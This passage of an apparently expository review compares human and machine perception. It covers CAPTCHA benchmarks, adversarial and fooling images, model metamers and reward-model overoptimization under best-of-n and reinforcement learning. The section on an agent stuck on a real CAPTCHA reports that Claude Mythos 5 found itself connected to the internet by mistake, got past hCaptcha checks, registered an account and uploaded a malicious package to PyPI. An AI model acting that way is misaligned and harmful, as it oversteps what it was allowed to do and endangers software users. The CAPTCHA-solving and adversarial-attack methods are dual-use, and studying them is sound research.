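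The same rule would also lower people's pass rate. A person who read 95% of the characters correctly would pass a ten-character puzzle only 60% of the time. Chong did not measure people's performance, but argues from how the examples look that people would find them easy. That may be true, but the study doesn't show how large the gap between people and machines was.

With the text version, models and people also start from different inputs. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which do not line up from row to row, so it can't directly see that the strokes of a letter sit above one another, as a person immediately can. The image version removes this difference, and models still did badly. Chong suggests that vision models pay too much attention to the small characters and too little to the large shape they form. The study did not test this.

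In the second task, models received audio of a synthetic voice asking a general-knowledge question and chose from five written answers, so guessing would score 20%. Chong then repeated the test with café noise, random noise, or two other voices in the background.

| Model | Clean | Café noise | Random noise | Other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 50% | 59% | 48% |
| Voxtral Small | 73% | 31% | 46% | 40% |
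| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 20% | 27% |

The best model got a quarter of the questions wrong even on clean recordings, so some of its errors had nothing to do with overlapping speech. Adding the extra voices lowered its accuracy by another 27 percentage points. This task has no human result either, and one would be especially useful because listeners often disagreed about the audio CAPTCHAs of 2010. Chong also notes that overlapping speech would be harder for people listening in a second language.

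Chong expects that models could learn to read ASCII art if trained on it, and sees no fundamental reason why it should be hard for them. The same applies to any puzzle that a program generates along with its answer, because an attacker could use the program to produce endless training examples. The network that read reCAPTCHA's text in 2013 was trained on millions of images. The scores in this section come from general-purpose models that were not trained this way, and a program trained for one puzzle might do much better.

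### An agent stuck on a real CAPTCHA

In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of a security test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and it needed an account to do so.

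The CAPTCHA on the registration page held the model up for a long time. Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026) reports that the transcript is 1,022 pages long. Hundreds of those pages concern checks run by hCaptcha and Fastly, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's timeline shows that the model also spent much of its first 560 actions, out of 1,881, looking for an email address and a phone number to register with.

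According to press accounts of the transcript, the model read a distorted word easily but had more trouble with puzzles that asked which picture did not belong. InternetUA describes it comparing two almost identical crocodiles and looking for the outline of a cat among gorillas. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that it kept going over the same images and doubting its conclusions. It also once failed to notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, which is a problem with browser use rather than image recognition.

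The time limit seems to have mattered most. InternetUA reports that after the model had learned to solve the picture puzzles, the website kept rejecting its answers because the model took more than two minutes to reason, and by then the challenge had expired. Once the model worked faster, it passed the check, registered an account and published the package.

In 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* compared three agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse, which Roundtable attributes to reasoning so slow that challenges timed out. A model that reasons longer to be more accurate can therefore pass less often, because even a correct answer can fail if it comes too late.

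Purpose-built programs had already done better on both services. Hossen and Hei's program solved about 96% of live hCaptcha challenges in 2021 (Searles and colleagues list it at 98%), and the program by Plesner and colleagues passed every session on reCAPTCHA v2. The puzzles and other checks may have changed since, so the results are not directly comparable. But the programs used small image classifiers that answer almost immediately, and an attacker could let a general agent run the browser and use a similar classifier for the pictures.

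A newer model may do better. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a web game made of CAPTCHA-like challenges. If the reports are right, the model can handle a wide variety of puzzles, but it might still fail a real website's checks, which may have stricter time limits and also look at browser data. The Mythos 5 run is limited evidence too, since it is one session with one model and gives no success rate.

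The table below summarizes the main results. The column on likely failure is partly judgment, because most of the studies did not test perception, memory and action separately. The human range in the last row comes from the two studies by Searles and colleagues in the previous section.

| Task | People | Best machine result | Date | Likely failure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | 89.5% | 31.0% (o4-mini) | October 2025 | Perception or reasoning | Kharlamova and colleagues |
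| Visual illusions | 87% | 0% | 2025 | Perception | Ding and colleagues |
| ASCII art, as images | Not measured | 0.16% (Gemini 3 Flash) | April 2026 | Perception | Chong |
| Overlapping voices | Not measured | 48% (Gemini 3 Flash) | April 2026 | Perception, some knowledge | Chong |
| Counting holes | 100% | 0% | 2026 | Perception | Liu and colleagues |
| Text visible only in motion | 100% | 0% | 2026 | Perception and memory, from still screenshots | Liu and colleagues |
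| Folding a cube | 100% | 20% (GPT-5.2, 1 of 5) | 2026 | Perception or memory | Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary jigsaw | 100% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.5, 3 of 5) | 2026 | Action | Liu and colleagues |
| Clicking red dots | 100% | 20%, or 100% with a hint | 2026 | Action | Liu and colleagues |
| reCAPTCHA v2, general agents | 81–93% | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 2025 | Action, partly speed | Roundtable |

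## What do people see in images built to fool a machine?

The puzzles in the previous section are easy for people and hard for programs. Researchers can also build images that a machine labels confidently but wrongly. They use the machine's own output to guide the search for these images, so the search is an extreme case of optimizing against a machine check. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people interpret these images.

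### Altered photographs and meaningless patterns

To make one kind of adversarial image, a program slightly changes the pixel values of an ordinary photograph until an image classifier gives a different answer. In the best-known example, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", though people still see the same panda. To make the other kind, called a *fooling image*, the program starts from noise or a simple pattern and keeps changing it until the classifier gives some label with high confidence. The resulting image does not need to resemble anything.

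Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random and kept whichever version scored highest for each label. Within 50 rounds it had produced patterns that a digit-reading network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits. A network with 1,000 object labels was harder to fool. When the algorithm varied each pixel independently, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. When it used formulas that draw regular, repeating shapes, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

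Many of the regular patterns had some connection to their labels. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search only had to find features that set a baseball apart from the other 999 labels, so the image didn't have to show a ball. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the classifier's confidence a little, so extra copies of a feature seem to have raised the score even when a real object would have fewer.

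The same drawing method can produce pictures that people recognize. On the website PicBreeder, visitors picked images they liked and the software bred new ones from them. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues show, the classifier's first guess was often related to the name a visitor had given the picture. This informal comparison suggests that selection by a classifier, not the drawing method, made the fooling images unrecognizable.

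Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network with the fooling images under a separate label. A new search found new fooling images, even after many rounds of retraining.

### A search with no viewer in it

Let x be the original image, r the change to it, and ŷ(x) the label the classifier gives. In the notation of Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the search for an altered photograph is:

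minimize ‖r‖ subject to ŷ(x + r) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, and researchers write ε for the limit they set on it. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2 means no red, green or blue value moves by more than two levels. If the goal is a particular wrong label t, the condition becomes ŷ(x + r) = t. In practice, researchers often fix ε and search within that limit for the change that most raises the wrong label's score. A fooling image has no original to stay close to, so the search just maximizes the score.

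A simplified classifier shows why small changes can be enough to fool a machine. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Raising each value by two levels where the weight is positive, and lowering it by two where the weight is negative, increases the total by about 301. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by less than 1. Real networks are more complicated, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe this kind of explanation as an early one, but the example shows how a search can find a change that random noise would almost never produce.

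Nothing in the formula refers to a human viewer. The classifier supplies the label, and ‖r‖ is calculated from pixel values. Researchers keep the change small because they assume people will still see the same thing, but the search doesn't test this. A change of eight levels counts the same in a clear sky as in thick grass, where people would be less likely to notice it. Similarly, training a generator on an automatic reward doesn't test what people see unless the reward draws on human ratings.

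### A glimpse of a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also influence people. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the image to imitate the eye's loss of detail away from the center of gaze. The changes were as large as 32 levels, which people could notice. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then flashing noise, and pressed a button for one of two labels, such as cat or dog.

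Any noise might make a picture harder to recognize, so as a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped change was just as strong, but it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants did worse with the original change than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes.

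In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane that the program had altered toward "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, so the noise did more than make the picture harder to recognize.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for an experiment with the same design, the same number of people in each group and apparently the same data. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped noise (Cohen's d = 0.66, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Elsayed and colleagues' altered images fooled the test networks 57–89% of the time, although those networks were not used to make the images.

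Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. Their evidence was informal. They invited readers to look at the examples and asked 13 participants by email about a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake. When Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people on cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial change and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that such large changes may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

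### Which omelet looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. People asked what such a picture shows will name the original object, so participants instead saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object.

In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same image, neither of which showed the object they were asked about. For example, one copy of an omelet image might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and participants judged at different times which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or noisier copy would choose the same one both times, and so would show no overall preference for the targeted label.

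Averaged over all sizes of change, participants chose the copy that matched the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of two levels, they chose it 52% of the time (d = 0.18), where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is too consistent to be an accident, but it is small for changes of two levels.

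People made few mistakes when identifying single images, even with changes of 16 levels. They still recognized a picture of an omelet, for example, though the noise could influence their choice between two nearly identical images.

Participants also preferred images altered with a self-attention network, a design first developed for language processing, over those altered with a convolutional network, the older standard for images (d = 0.91). The self-attention network's changes followed edges in the picture more closely, and people's choices were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges.

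### Guessing the machine's answer

The researchers who made the images in these experiments had human viewers in mind. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead used existing images that other researchers had made only to fool machines. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess what those answers were. About 200 people took part in each experiment, except one with 400.

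Participants chose the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time when shown fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues. Another experiment used photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. The patches had caused a classifier to mislabel the photographs, for example by labeling a subway train "milk can". In that experiment, 87% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance.

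In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to counting people this way. Someone who matches the machine on 2 of 48 images beats the chance rate of 1 in 48, so they count the same as someone who matches it on all 48. The researchers calculated that even blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement by this method. They instead calculated the average agreement for each experiment.

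| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular fooling images, against a random label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Regular fooling images, against the machine's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Regular fooling images, against all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images that look like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
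| Photographs with a noisy corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People beat chance in every row, but with 48 labels they still disagreed with the machine about nine times in ten.

Dujmović and colleagues also argued that a forced choice measures what people can guess rather than what they see. One fooling image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which a classifier labels "volcano". If the other options are random, a person can pick "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange and curved. So the researchers replaced the random options with lighter, missile and table lamp, which also fit the image. When they did this for ten images, people's agreement with the classifier fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with more than 99% confidence.

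In another experiment, the researchers generated their own static-like images to fool two networks. People agreed with the machine at chance level, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that participants probably did not recognize most of the images spontaneously, but they reply that the classifier also has to pick the best label on its list, so a fair comparison should force people to choose too. When the researchers asked "What is this?" instead of telling people to guess the machine's answer, and offered the same 48 labels, agreement stayed at about 10%.

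The reply shows that the machine's labels are not arbitrary, since people can often find something in the image that suggests them. It doesn't show that the labels match what people see. A person looking at the orange curve can find several labels equally plausible, while the classifier assigns nearly all its confidence to one. A program that used this classifier to check generated pictures for volcanoes would pass the image. Most people who wanted a picture of a volcano would presumably reject it, making it a false acceptance, even if they could guess why it passed.

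### The same sounds and easier questions

Experiments on speech show how much the measured gap depends on the question. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition program could still transcribe them, and reported that 0% of listeners could. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips with the same method and asked questions with only two possible answers. They recruited 100 people for each experiment and kept only those who passed checks on their attention and sound equipment, an average of 77%.

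| Question | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Which of these two clips is speech, and which is speech played backwards? | 70.6% |
| Is this clip speech? | 62.2% |
| Which word comes next in this phrase? | 67.6% |
| The same, when listeners played the clip only once, before seeing the options | 69.8% |
| What is the answer to this spoken sum? | 64.6% |

The sums are the most demanding test, because a listener who mishears one number will usually get the wrong answer. If we assume for simplicity that listeners either understand a sum or guess, a score of p means they understood a share 2p − 1 of the sums, or about 29%. If the program correctly recognized every clip, the gap between it and the listeners would be 100 percentage points for transcription and about 71 for sums.

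The simplification leaves out partial understanding, since hearing one number can help a listener rule out an answer. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The sums used a small vocabulary, and the phrases to complete were well-known sayings that listeners in an earlier experiment had found easiest to identify as speech. The results show that "0%" understated what people could hear, but they don't give a single figure to replace it.

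The best question depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher studying whether phone owners would notice a hidden command can reasonably ask listeners whether a clip is speech. Asking them to transcribe it is a better test of whether they could follow a public announcement without help.

### Images that a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked which differences between images a network ignores. In color vision, *metamers* are physically different lights that look identical to people. A *model metamer* is an image or sound that a network responds to almost exactly as it does to a natural one.

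To make one, the researchers chose a stage of the network and recorded its internal activity A(x) for a natural image x. They then started from noise and adjusted it to make the following distance as small as possible:

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

In these networks, each stage depends only on the one before, so if x and x′ produce closely matching activity at one stage, they also match at every later stage, including the final label. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognize objects, people should recognize x′ as the same kind of object as x.

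About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the last stages, where many images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks and with two speech networks, for which listeners chose from 793 words. Neither training networks without labels nor training them to rely less on texture solved the problem.

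An insensitive question is unlikely to explain these failures. People only had to choose one of 16 categories, so even a faint resemblance could have raised their scores.

The most effective change was *adversarial training*, in which developers generate altered images that fool a network while it is learning and train it to label them correctly. People recognized metamers from these networks much better, though still not as well as natural images. Training with random noise of the same strength did not have this benefit. It is unclear why adversarial training helps, because among networks trained this way, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognizable metamers.

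Feather and colleagues also found that the metamers people couldn't recognize were often unrecognizable to other networks too. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some image changes that affect both people and other networks. Checking images with a second network that wasn't used in the optimization might catch some of these metamers.

Adversarial training also changes what an attack on the network looks like to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used several networks to alter pictures of nine kinds of animal. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine. The largest changes from an adversarially trained network led people to choose a different animal about 90% of the time, while changes of the same size from a standard network had little effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular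 animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues call the changes small, but they measure size across the whole image. Their limit would allow every pixel value to change by about 20 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, more than Veerabadran and colleagues used in their comparisons. Size alone can't explain the result, though, because changes made with the standard network had the same limit.

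If most people see a bird in a picture that used to show a dog, then arguably the picture now shows a bird, and neither they nor a classifier that says "bird" has been fooled. Optimizing against a network that shares more of people's sensitivities can therefore produce images that people label the same way. People typically needed changes about twice as strong as the networks did, so the match was incomplete.

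### Noise that protects CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA designers can use the same difference between how people and programs see images to defend against bots. Unlike ordinary distortion, adversarial noise is meant to fool only the program. Designers can add as much noise as people will tolerate, because it doesn't need to be invisible.

*Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) reports a test in which 125 volunteers, most of them using smartphones, solved 92.8% of ordinary four-character puzzles and 88.0% of those protected with noise meant to fool a machine. With six characters, the figures were 87.2% and 82.2%. On puzzles that asked them to find a matching picture, they scored about 80% with or without the noise. A network that read 95.87% of the ordinary four-character puzzles read none of the protected ones. Volunteers always did the ordinary puzzles first, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty.

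The protection weakened when the attacker trained the solver on protected examples. The solver passed 21–28% of the puzzles when those examples were made with other networks, and 39–49% when they were made with the network the designers had used. At either rate, an attacker who can try many times would get through.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, protected text CAPTCHAs by combining noise, varied backgrounds and letters that mix in pixels from a second, misleading letter. Mechanical Turk workers solved 91.25% of 400 protected four-character puzzles. The researchers did not test them on unprotected versions. One network's pass rate, estimated by multiplying its success rates for single characters, fell from 95% on unprotected puzzles to less than one in a million on protected ones. The best of the networks shown read 7% of protected characters,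 which gives about 24 passes per million puzzles.

Shao and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 protected examples that people had labeled, but the networks read only about 2–11% of characters on average once the backgrounds changed. A website could defend against these solvers by changing its backgrounds, as long as attackers did not keep collecting new examples.

Newer attackers can collect labels automatically. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes the abstract of a study that pairs a fast image detector with a vision-language model. Noise aimed at the detector cut its accuracy to 0% but did not affect the vision-language model, so the system used that model's answers as labels to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly changes to the website's noise, the detector recovered every time, even when the model supplying the labels was only about 70%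 accurate.

### Vision-language models

An attacker can also fool vision-language models by targeting them. Unlike the older classifiers, these models answer in sentences, so they could describe a picture as looking a little like a volcano without being one. Zhou and Firestone's point that a classifier must choose from a list therefore doesn't explain these models' mistakes.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that use changes of at most four levels to try to make a model report the content of a different picture. The main experiments used the model Qwen3-VL and compared three methods at five limits on the size of the changes, for a total of 7,035 altered images and 1,920 altered videos. The measure of success was also a machine check, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers.

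Models can get details wrong as well as the main object. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) gives examples from an attack that uses wrinkle-like distortions. Models that had answered correctly before the distortion then counted two animals instead of three, wrongly described a fighter jet's engines as running, and answered that a dog was not a dog.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people notice such changes. Participants marked each of 25 altered and 25 untouched images as altered or clean. They caught 42% of the altered images when the limit was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8. These rates mean little without the number of false alarms. If participants also marked 27.4% of the clean images as altered, their result at the 8-level limit would be no better than guessing.

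A second test in the same study compared four attack methods. Ten people saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They were told that exactly half were altered, but all 40 were. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Everyone had to pick half the images, which fixed the average at 50%, so the test ranks the methods but does not show how often people would notice the alterations from any of them.

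In both tests, people judged whether an image had been altered, but the attacks change how a model labels what the image shows. A person can notice grain in a photograph and still correctly count three animals in it. To measure directly how differently people and models interpret an altered image, researchers would have to compare their answers to the same question about it.

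## Why can optimization widen a gap that began small?

Researchers made adversarial images to fool a machine, but developers who optimize against a machine check usually want good outputs. Many generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. This still favors outputs that the check overrates, because an error in an output's favor raises its score just as real quality does. The effect on quality depends on how many candidates the developers generate and what kinds of errors the check makes.

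### Picking the best of many

An output's machine score is M = H + e, where H is the value people would give the output and e is the check's error. Suppose H and e are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, with standard deviations s_H and s_e. An average output then has a value of zero, and the check is right on average.

If an output scores m and has value h, its error must be m − h. The probability of that combination is proportional to:

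exp(−h² / 2s_H² − (m − h)² / 2s_e²)

For a fixed m, this is another bell curve in h, so its peak is also its mean. The peak is where h/s_H² = (m − h)/s_e², which gives:

E[H | M = m] = m · s_H² / (s_H² + s_e²)

The formula also applies to the winner of a best-of-n search, because the developer chose it by its score alone.

Let s_H = 1 and s_e = 0.5. The fraction is 1/1.25, so on average an output's value is 80% of its score. The table shows what happens as the developer generates more samples. In its last three columns, an output passes the check if its score is at least 2, and people count it as a success if its value is at least 2.

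| Samples | Average score of the winner | Average human value | Score minus value | Pass rate | Human success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 31.3% | 18.0% | 13.3 points |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 97.7% | 65.3% | 32.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 100% | 95.4% | 4.6 points |

Between 10 and 1,000 samples, the difference between the machine's score and the human value doubles, but so does the human value. Evidence of a widening gap is therefore not evidence of falling quality, or vice versa. The gap in pass rates even shrinks at the end, because by then most of the overrated winners are also good enough for people.

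A developer who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them by multiplying every score by 0.8. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of error as, for that reason, probably the easiest to beat. The corrected score predicts the winner's value better, but the ranking doesn't change, so the developer would still pick the same output.

### Rare but large errors

Quality can fall if the check occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose one generated bakery sign in 1,000 has a background texture that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of how well the letters are drawn, and everything else is as before. With 10 samples, the texture hardly matters. With 100, the winner's average value is about 2.0, slightly below the 2.24 in the table. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one sign has the texture and wins because of it. The average value falls to about 1.2,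 while the average score rises to almost 8.

The developers might not know about the problem. If they compared the check with human ratings on 200 random signs, there would be an 82% chance that none had the texture. The scores and ratings would have a correlation of about 0.9, so the check would look very accurate.

A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With errors like these, a larger search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises, so the top scores are almost entirely error. If the error's tail is light enough and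 value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which also models the score as value plus error, shows that with power-law errors, a common heavy-tailed kind, scores and value can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs.

It is unclear how often real checks have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one from OpenAssistant and one called Starling. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for text written by a language model, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly, but found none that scored high enough to cause this problem. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed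 too, but don't prove it.

### Errors that depend on the output

Independent errors can erase the benefit of selection, but they can't make the chosen output worse than an average one. For any given error, a better output scores higher, so it is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. Quality can fall below its starting level only if the errors are related to the kind of output.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyzed a simple case. A language model generates n answers to a problem, some right and some wrong, and a reward model picks one. Right answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Both sets of scores are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with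 n and then falls toward zero. In small samples the higher average matters most, but in large ones the top score increasingly comes from the more variable group. The two groups' top scores are about equal when n is near:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best number of samples, but it shows that a modest difference in variability can determine whether 100 samples help or hurt.

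A search can also reach outputs unlike any that the check's developers tested. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, since they often contain more information. Past some length this stops being true, but the training data included few answers that long, so the model keeps giving longer answers higher scores. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization moves a generator toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. The fooling images in the previous section are extreme cases, since the classifiers' training photographs included nothing like them.

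### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated this way: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

| Variant | Why the score and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The best of 1,000 signs scores 3.62 but is worth 2.90 |
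| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the score was known to work | A generator drifts toward strange letter shapes that the OCR program still reads |
| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | Well-made signs tend to have high contrast, but raising the contrast doesn't repair a broken K |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score | A sign maker who is paid for each pass prints a tiny, clean "BAKERY" in the corner |

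The texture example and heavy-tailed error are severe cases, but they still belong to the regressional variant because the errors are unrelated to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this variant affects every inexact measure. They model it with normal errors, and in that model expected quality keeps rising as optimization increases.

They divide the extremal variant into two kinds. In the first, the developers fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through part of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge was designed to measure and the gauge starts to read too low. *Embedded Agency* argues that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp. Data from ordinary outputs may contain no hint of it.

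### How far the generator has moved

To study how quality changes under optimization, researchers need a measure of how much optimization has taken place. A common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimized generator and the original one:

KL = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the optimized generator produces output x, Q(x) is its probability before optimization, and the sum is over all possible outputs. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the generator assigns more probability to outputs that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

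For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so each extra nat requires almost three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning can move a generator much further because each training step builds on the last.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as the KL divergence grows. The researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold judge.

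Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R(d) be the average gain in gold score over the original generator. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β bends the curve downward more strongly. If β were zero, quality would grow in proportion to d, as it would for an ideal optimizer under the normal, independent errors at the start of this section. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

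The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion samples, so a developer using best-of-n would run out of computing power long before then. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula for this curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

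The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so equal KL divergences don't represent equal amounts of optimization across methods.

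One of their examples shows both the widening gap and the weakness of using a model as the true judge. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold judge gave it 0.48. Among 100, the small model's top choice was a description of a tornado. Its own score for the top answer had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top choice was a description of potholes. The gold judge gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The curves describe how one model's scores diverge from another's, and people could start to disagree with the gold judge before or after that point.

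### Limiting the search with a KL penalty

Developers often try to prevent this kind of failure by subtracting a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that training maximizes:

average reward − λ · KL

A larger λ keeps the generator closer to the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The generator moved less, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that early stopping and KL penalties were also the usual remedies in image generation, with little statistical evidence of how well they worked.

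The penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that one output in a million gets a score of 10,000 because of an error. A generator that learns to produce such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by about 100. This adds only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence, whereas picking the better of two samples adds 0.19. The other 99% of outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there is always some generator with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They add that training wouldn't necessarily find such a generator, and that none exists if the reward has an upper limit.

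### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the generator's outputs by comparing them with answers written by people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization a reward model can withstand if it learns from more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

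√min(log C, K)

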